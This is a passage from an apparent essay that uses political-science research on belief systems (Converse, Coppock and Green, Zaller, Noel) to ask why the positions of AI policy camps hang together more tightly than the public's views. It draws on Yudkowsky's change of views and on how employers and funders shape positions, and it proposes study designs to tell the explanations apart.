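No published study seems to have put the same AI questions to members of the three camps and to the public. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, the study closest in design to Converse's, surveyed 1,100 local Canadian politicians and 5,510 of their constituents. Politicians most often thought AI would complement workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Constituents were more likely to expect AI to replace workers, and they wanted protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the two groups' make-up. It varied by place, since politicians were more sceptical of the economic benefits where automation had already had a large effect.

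That comparison is about which beliefs each group holds, not whose beliefs are more tightly connected, and local politicians aren't camp members. Other researchers have compared the public with AI experts. Rafe and colleagues cite one such study, of AI scientists, and Lundgren and Tallberg cite another, by Pew. But an expert may belong to any camp or none, so averaging experts' views can hide the disagreements that define the camps.

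A direct test would require asking camp members and the public the same questions about extinction, discrimination, open weights and the other disputed issues, with some statements worded positively and some negatively. Asking everyone twice would let researchers correct for unreliable answers. Without such a test, the belief that camp members' views on AI predict one another better than the public's do is based on research into other political issues and on what camp members say and do in public.

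## Why the camps' positions hang together more tightly than the public's

Converse thought opinions come in packages for logical, psychological and social reasons. He considered the logical reasons the least important and the social ones the most important, even for politicians, whose opinions fitted together best.

Some combinations of opinions are logically inconsistent, such as wanting the government to spend more, collect less in taxes and reduce its deficit. Yet in the surveys Converse used, Americans who favoured more welfare services were also more insistent on cutting taxes. People usually notice a contradiction only if they think about the ideas together. In an experiment Converse cites, McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody pointed out the connections, but the students contradicted themselves less when they answered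 again a week later. People who work on AI think about it far more often than voters do, which alone should make their views more consistent.

Psychological constraint comes from a general outlook, which Converse called a "crowning posture", that makes many specific opinions seem to belong together. The connections can feel logical to believers even when they aren't. For example, withdrawing from the secular world doesn't logically require rejecting machinery. The Shakers, an American religious community, dressed plainly, shared their property and lived apart, but unlike the Amish, they loved machinery and built a forerunner of the washing machine.

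Social constraint has two forms. First, people in the same position in society often share interests and information, which lead them to similar views. Second, very few people work out a belief system for themselves. Everyone else receives it as a package, and learns what goes with what more easily than why. Converse describes a man who called himself a strong socialist because socialists stood up for workers. He wanted private business to run housing and electricity, and nobody had told him that socialists were expected to oppose this.

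Applied to AI, these ideas lead to at least six explanations of why camp members' positions might be more closely linked than voters'. Several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| One premise implies the rest | People who change their minds about the premise also change their policies, without anyone telling them to |
| Shared values | People with the same values reach the same positions even if they have never met |
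| Common funders, forums and employers | People take on the package after they join, and change it when they move |
| Punishment for inconsistency | People are more consistent in public than in private |
| Alliances | A camp takes up new causes when it gains new allies |
| Selection | The package looks much looser among people chosen by occupation |

### Changing one opinion at a time

Coppock and Green tested whether a change in one political opinion spreads to others. In their main experiment, participants read either nothing or one of four published opinion pieces, each making a libertarian case on a single subject: rail funding, a flat income tax, health care for veterans, or the regulation of Wall Street. They then answered four questions on every subject. All the pieces criticised government waste or interference in markets, so a reader persuaded by one had some reason to agree more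 with the others.

The experiment included two groups of ordinary Americans, recruited through the online services MTurk and Lucid, and an elite group of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. In the elite group, 97 per cent read the news at least daily.

| | Elite | MTurk | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,181 | 3,001 | 2,524 |
| Average correlation between answers on different subjects | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
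| Effect on the subject of the piece (standard deviations) | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Effect on the other subjects (standard deviations) | 0.01 | 0.004 | −0.02 |

The elite group's opinions were more closely correlated, as Converse would have expected. The pieces persuaded people in all three groups, but only on the subject they had read about. Nine of the 144 effects on other subjects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. Coppock and Green also found no delayed effects ten days or a month later.

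The result is less precise for elites than for the public. The best estimate is that 6 per cent of the change spread to other subjects, but the margin of error runs from −26 to +26 per cent. The experiment therefore rules out that elites revise their whole outlook whenever they change one opinion, but they may still modestly revise their other opinions.

Two further experiments looked for spillovers where they seemed more likely, though only among ordinary people. In one, 1,087 participants said whether employers should be free to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. Some read a version about employers "who have deeply held religious convictions", which raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. But this wording didn't make them more willing to excuse officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, or more supportive of school prayer. When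 Coppock and Green repeated the experiment with almost 3,000 people, the reference to religion made participants slightly less willing to excuse the officials.

The other experiment, which repeated an earlier study by Trump and White, used a graph of income inequality. Zooming in on the vertical scale made the increase look dramatic, and the share of people who believed inequality had risen went up by 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 in the repeat. Belief that the economic system was fair fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the repeat. Neither fall was statistically significant, but both were in the direction that dynamic constraint predicts. Their weighted average, a fall of about 0.10 standard deviations, narrowly misses significance, so a small spillover is plausible here.

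### Chiding people into consistency

Coppock and Green suggest that pressure from other people could explain how elites' opinions became correlated, even if elites don't adjust their other opinions when one changes. They tested part of this idea on participants who said they wanted a smaller government with fewer services but also wanted more spending on education. The researchers sent half of them a message pointing out the inconsistency and asked them about education again. All participants then gave their views on five other kinds of spending, and the researchers averaged each person's answers on a scale from −1 (cut everything) to +1 (increase everything).

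The message lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.14 among 299 MTurk participants and from 0.23 to 0.08 among 609 people on Lucid. A polite reminder therefore changed opinions on subjects it didn't mention, which a persuasive article hadn't done. These supporters of small government still wanted slightly more spending on average. The results for people with the opposite inconsistency were too imprecise to be informative.

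No elites took part in this experiment. Coppock and Green reason that party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticise politicians for inconsistency every day, while hardly anyone criticises ordinary voters for it. Their argument is plausible but untested. Participants may also have changed their answers to avoid looking foolish, without changing their minds.

People in the AI debate do criticise their own allies. The safety camp, for example, has argued over Anthropic and over Scott Alexander's essay. But Anthropic still builds AI and Alexander still holds his view, so criticism doesn't always produce agreement. It might have more effect on a junior researcher who needs a grant than on a famous blogger.

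### Does this rule out logic in the AI debate?

These experiments count against the idea that people derive their policy views from a general principle and update them together. If elites thought this way, learning about government failure in one area should have changed their views on others. It didn't, yet their opinions across areas were correlated, so the correlations probably came from somewhere else.

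The experiments are less informative about beliefs that support several policies at once. An article about veterans waiting for a doctor gives readers no reason to support a flat tax unless they draw a general lesson from it. Deciding that open weights are harmless is likewise no reason to stop fearing superintelligence. But someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence will be easy to control loses the main reason to support a worldwide ban. The inequality experiment comes closest to testing this kind of link, but its result was the least clear.

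Coppock and Green acknowledge that the people who changed their minds may also have been those whose opinions were least connected. They also cite an exception, a study by other researchers in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights changed people's views on gay rights as well. Opinions about AI are newer than opinions about taxes, so they may be less settled.

There is some evidence from the AI debate itself that policies can outlast the premises that first supported them. Marc Andreessen kept effective accelerationism's opposition to regulation after dropping the thermodynamics its founders had used to justify it. He wasn't being illogical, since he had other arguments, especially Hayek's. But his case suggests that thermodynamics wasn't what held the camp's positions together.

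### Knowing what goes with what

Voters can't adopt a package of positions they have never come across. Freeder, Lenz and Turney studied voters' knowledge of these packages in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019), using American and British surveys in which the same people were interviewed more than once. Participants gave their own positions on several issues and placed the parties or candidates on the same scales. The researchers counted a person as knowing what goes with what on an issue if they placed the two sides in the correct order in both interviews.

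An American survey interviewed the same people between 1972 and 1976 about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, public health insurance and aid to minorities. People who could correctly place the candidates on these issues had more stable views themselves. The correlation between their own average position in the first and last interviews was 0.88 for those who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, compared with 0.36 for those who did so on none. General political knowledge mattered much less, with correlations of 0.57 for the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 for the most knowledgeable fifth. Only 8 per cent of people got all four issues right, and 35 per cent got none.

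The estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of Americans have constrained opinions comes from Freeder and colleagues, although they measured whether opinions stayed the same over time. The two are related, because answers given almost at random can't reliably predict one another. Their results also suggest that much of the instability is in people's opinions, so unreliable survey questions are not the only reason the public looks disorganised. Across six surveys, averaging four questions instead of using one raised the correlation over time by 0.18. Even with the averaged questions, the correlation was 0.48 higher among people who made four correct placements than among those who made none.

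People who knew more tended to have more stable opinions, but mostly if they agreed with their party. They may have adopted the party's positions, or they may have cared about the issue and chosen a party that shared their view. Freeder and colleagues don't favor either explanation.

An AI version of the test would ask people where MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR stand on open weights. Most camp members could probably answer, while most voters probably haven't heard of all three. This difference in knowledge helps explain why voters' positions would be loosely connected, but it is a weaker explanation for why the camps' positions are tightly connected, because a person can know exactly what their camp expects and still disagree.

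Well-informed voters' positions on older issues are closely linked. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) reports a 2008 survey of registered voters. In the best-informed quarter, 84 per cent of those who favoured higher taxes on the rich wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27 per cent of everyone else. That works out to a gamma of about 0.87. Converse's highest average gamma for congressional candidates in 1958 was 0.53.

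A view on taxes does not obviously imply a view on abortion. Zaller also describes how the parties swapped sides on the deficit. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it very important in 2007, when George W. Bush was running a deficit, and less likely in 2011, when Barack Obama was running one. The gap was largest among the best informed, who presumably understood the arguments about deficits best but also knew best what their side was supposed to think.

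### Who puts the packages together

Converse thought that a tiny number of people assemble belief systems, which others then spread. In *Listening to the Coalition Merchants*, Hans Noel looked for this process in American magazines and newspapers from 1830 to 1990. According to Econlib (2011), he recorded at twenty-year intervals the positions that prominent commentators took, then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many answers.

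Noel (2014), in *Political Ideologies and Political Parties in America*, concludes that liberalism and conservatism developed independently of the parties and then reshaped them. Noel argues that commentators' ideologies strongly influenced the coalitions that party leaders later built over slavery, civil rights and abortion. For much of the twentieth century, the division between liberals and conservatives didn't match the one between Democrats and Republicans. In Noel's account, activists pressed both parties to fit the ideologies and eventually succeeded.

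The order of events supports this account, but commentators might instead have been quick to notice changes already under way. Editors may also prefer writers with a clear ideology, which would make commentators look more consistent than other educated people.

Accelerationism similarly went from two pseudonymous writers to the White House in about three years, with help from a venture capital firm. The commentators Noel studied had no such help and generally had to wait much longer.

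Activists can also tie positions together by forming alliances. According to Zaller, feminists won a place in the Democratic Party despite some resistance from union and civil rights leaders, while religious conservatives did the same in a Republican Party that had shown little interest in restricting abortion. Members who had joined for other reasons then tended to adopt the new position. In a study he cites, the correlation between party and views on abortion rose from 0.07 in 1982 to 0.22 in 1997, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Some people who cared deeply about abortion changed parties instead. Zaller suspects that many of the others professed the new position without much conviction, in exchange for allies on the issues they cared about.

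Justen says the AI safety camp took up new causes, such as child safety, as it grew after 2023. Alliances may explain this too, but chatbots also became much more capable and popular in those years, so the camp may have been responding to new evidence. The fight over preemption is a counterexample to the alliance theory, since Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders campaigned on the same side without adopting each other's politics.

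### Yudkowsky's reversal

Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind is the best-documented test of whether expecting superintelligence leads to a particular set of policies. He grew up with something close to today's accelerationist package, which he received as a whole. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls his father saying that modern regulators would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read a book by Jerry Pournelle that attacked environmental pessimists and people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. He remembers a clear line between the good guys and the bad guys.

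In *Sites*, a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined "open-source seed AI code" helping to bring about the Singularity before anyone had time to panic. In his email signature, he said he was voting for Libertarians. He also wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, partly "to add cohesiveness to the community", so he was deliberately assembling a package of positions for other people.

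He already knew that humanity might die out, and *The Plan to Singularity* defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. But he hoped that a being more intelligent than humans would have enough power to prevent such a catastrophe, so he saw building one quickly as a safety measure. The same fear of extinction and expectation of superintelligence therefore led him to support the opposite of his present programme.

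Yudkowsky changed his view of whether a superintelligence would be benevolent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated benevolence as a design problem that someone had to solve. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realising around late 2002 that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to build such a machine. He wrote that he had spent six years avoiding any real change to his plans.

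This is good evidence against the claim that short timelines or fear of extinction lead to support for slowing AI down. It is also some evidence that logic ties positions together, because Yudkowsky's policies changed after a belief they depended on had changed. But the change was slow, even for someone who had made a career of clear thinking. According to the contents page of *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, he also told the story as a lesson in how people cling to false beliefs. People tend to make such stories tidier than the events were.

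Yudkowsky also didn't replace all his positions at once. In a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky began his answer with a "libertarian" test he had once proposed. By then he preferred that research on human-level AI go unpublished, so he had changed his mind about openness but apparently kept some of his suspicion of government.

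Shane Legg had also been on the Extropians' mailing list and, like Yudkowsky, expected superintelligence, but he drew a different conclusion about strategy. In a comment on the 2008 post, he told Yudkowsky that working out how to make AI friendly would take longer than building it, so anyone who insisted on solving that first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky answered that people in the field always said someone else would win. Two years later, according to Justen, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who soon funded their new company, DeepMind.

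Yudkowsky also can't have copied his later package from an existing safety camp, because he helped create that camp. Perhaps logic matters more for the few people who put a package together, and social life matters more for the many who join later. This would fit both his history and Converse's theory.

### Did the job change the beliefs?

Members of a camp share many employers, funders and friends. Justen notes that Holden Karnofsky, who moved from the safety camp's largest funder to Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. A senior grantmaker at the same foundation sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Bristow and colleagues add that the ethics and safety camps come from different academic disciplines and have often had little contact. Ethics researchers complain that affluent, highly educated white men dominate the safety camp and that their backgrounds limit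 what they notice. This complaint is close to Converse's point that people in the same position share interests and information.

But in several well-known cases, the beliefs came before the job. Seven senior employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they didn't trust its leaders to take safety seriously enough. Timnit Gebru wrote critically about large language models while still at Google. Karnofsky's foundation made AI risk an official focus nine years before he joined Anthropic.

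Greg Brockman's history is more ambiguous. He reportedly organised a reading group for LessWrong, the safety camp's favourite forum, before he co-founded OpenAI, and he later helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes state regulation of AI. Reading the forum evidently didn't commit him to the camp's policies. His company's interests may have influenced him, or he may never have accepted those policies.

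Employees can also disagree with their employers. Some AI company staff supported SB 1047, and an OpenAI employee helped fund the populist Guardrails Alliance.

Money and employers may still matter despite these examples. Foundations give grants to people they agree with, and companies prefer to hire people who believe in the work. This can link a package of views to a funder without changing anyone's mind, because people with a different combination of views find it harder to make a career in the field. Famous resignations are also easier to find than gradual changes of opinion by people who stayed.

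Other people changed one position and kept most of the rest. Dario Amodei decided in 2026 that companies should slow down, but he still opposed a pause and supported export controls. Bernie Sanders began warning about the dangers of advanced AI and kept campaigning against concentrated wealth. Andreessen went from supporting Democrats to supporting Trump, but his enthusiasm for technology apparently changed little. He resembles the voters who changed parties over abortion, although his issue was reportedly tax.

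### How much of the tightness comes from selection

Camps are bound to look tightly organised if people define them by agreement. Justen defines a tribe as people who share core beliefs as well as events, funding or forums. He leaves academic AI researchers off his list because they lack a shared ideology, and China hawks because they don't form a coherent group. These choices are sensible for a guide to organised movements, but they exclude groups with loosely bundled positions.

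Visibility has a similar effect. Suppose 400 AI professionals hold two unrelated opinions, with 100 people in each of the four possible combinations. Suppose also that journalists and conference organisers notice 60 per cent of those whose combination fits a camp, but only 20 per cent of the rest.

| | Restrict open weights | Do not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Fear extinction | 60 | 20 |
| Do not fear extinction | 20 | 60 |

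Gamma is (3600 − 400) / (3600 + 400) = 0.8 among the people observers notice, but 0 among all 400. An observer would conclude that the two opinions were closely connected, when people with a familiar combination were just easier to quote.

Bristow and colleagues call the familiar picture of two warring camps a pair of stereotypes, which suggests that the camps look tighter partly because of who is chosen to represent them. But selection can't easily explain the results for other political issues. Converse studied every candidate on a list who answered his questions, and Coppock and Green recruited elites by occupation. Both found more constraint in these groups than among the public. Severin Field's survey of AI experts didn't recruit people to represent rival camps either, and it still found clusters of related beliefs. Some of the camps' tightness is probably real, but there is no good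 estimate of how much.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could start by recruiting by occupation, including people who write AI papers, company employees, advocates, journalists and congressional staff who handle technology. If their opinions were nearly as loosely connected as the public's, selection would explain most of the difference between the camps and the public.

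Researchers could then assign participants to groups at random. One group would read a strong case that people can or can't control advanced AI, and another would read an argument only about open weights. If people hold their views together because the positions are logically connected, the first group should change its mind on several policies and the second on just one. Half of each group could answer anonymously and half under their own names. If people were much more consistent when others could see their answers, that would suggest social pressure.

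The researchers would also need to follow the same people for several years and record their jobs, funders and forums. An easier approach would be to compare applicants who only just win a fellowship with those who only just miss one. The two groups are probably very similar, so if their opinions later diverge, the fellowship is a likely cause. Asking both groups about their values at the start would show whether people with the same values already held the same positions before the fellowship.

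The main difficulty is sample size. Coppock and Green had 2,181 elite participants and still couldn't rule out that a quarter of a change in opinion on one subject spread to others. A yearly study of AI professionals may not be able to recruit many more than a quarter as many people, and at that size the margin of error would be about twice as wide. Such a study could detect a package of positions that changed as a whole, but it would probably miss small adjustments.

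### Signs that parties are passing packages on to voters

If the parties settle on opposing sets of positions on AI, voters may learn them the way they learned the parties' positions on abortion and taxes. The partisan gap over regulating AI in the United States may be an early sign of this, but it didn't widen between the winter and summer of 2026.

The parties also give their supporters mixed signals on AI, so voters have no clear party line to follow. Sacks and Bannon, who both speak for parts of Trump's coalition, disagree about preemption. On the left, construction unions and environmentalists disagree about data centres.

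If parties are passing packages of positions on to voters, Zaller's examples suggest that the partisan gap should appear first among the best-informed voters. It should also cover issues few voters have thought about, such as open weights. A change of president would be a clearer test. If a Democratic president kept the same AI rules and Republicans suddenly became the ones who thought them too weak, they would be treating AI much as they treated the deficit.
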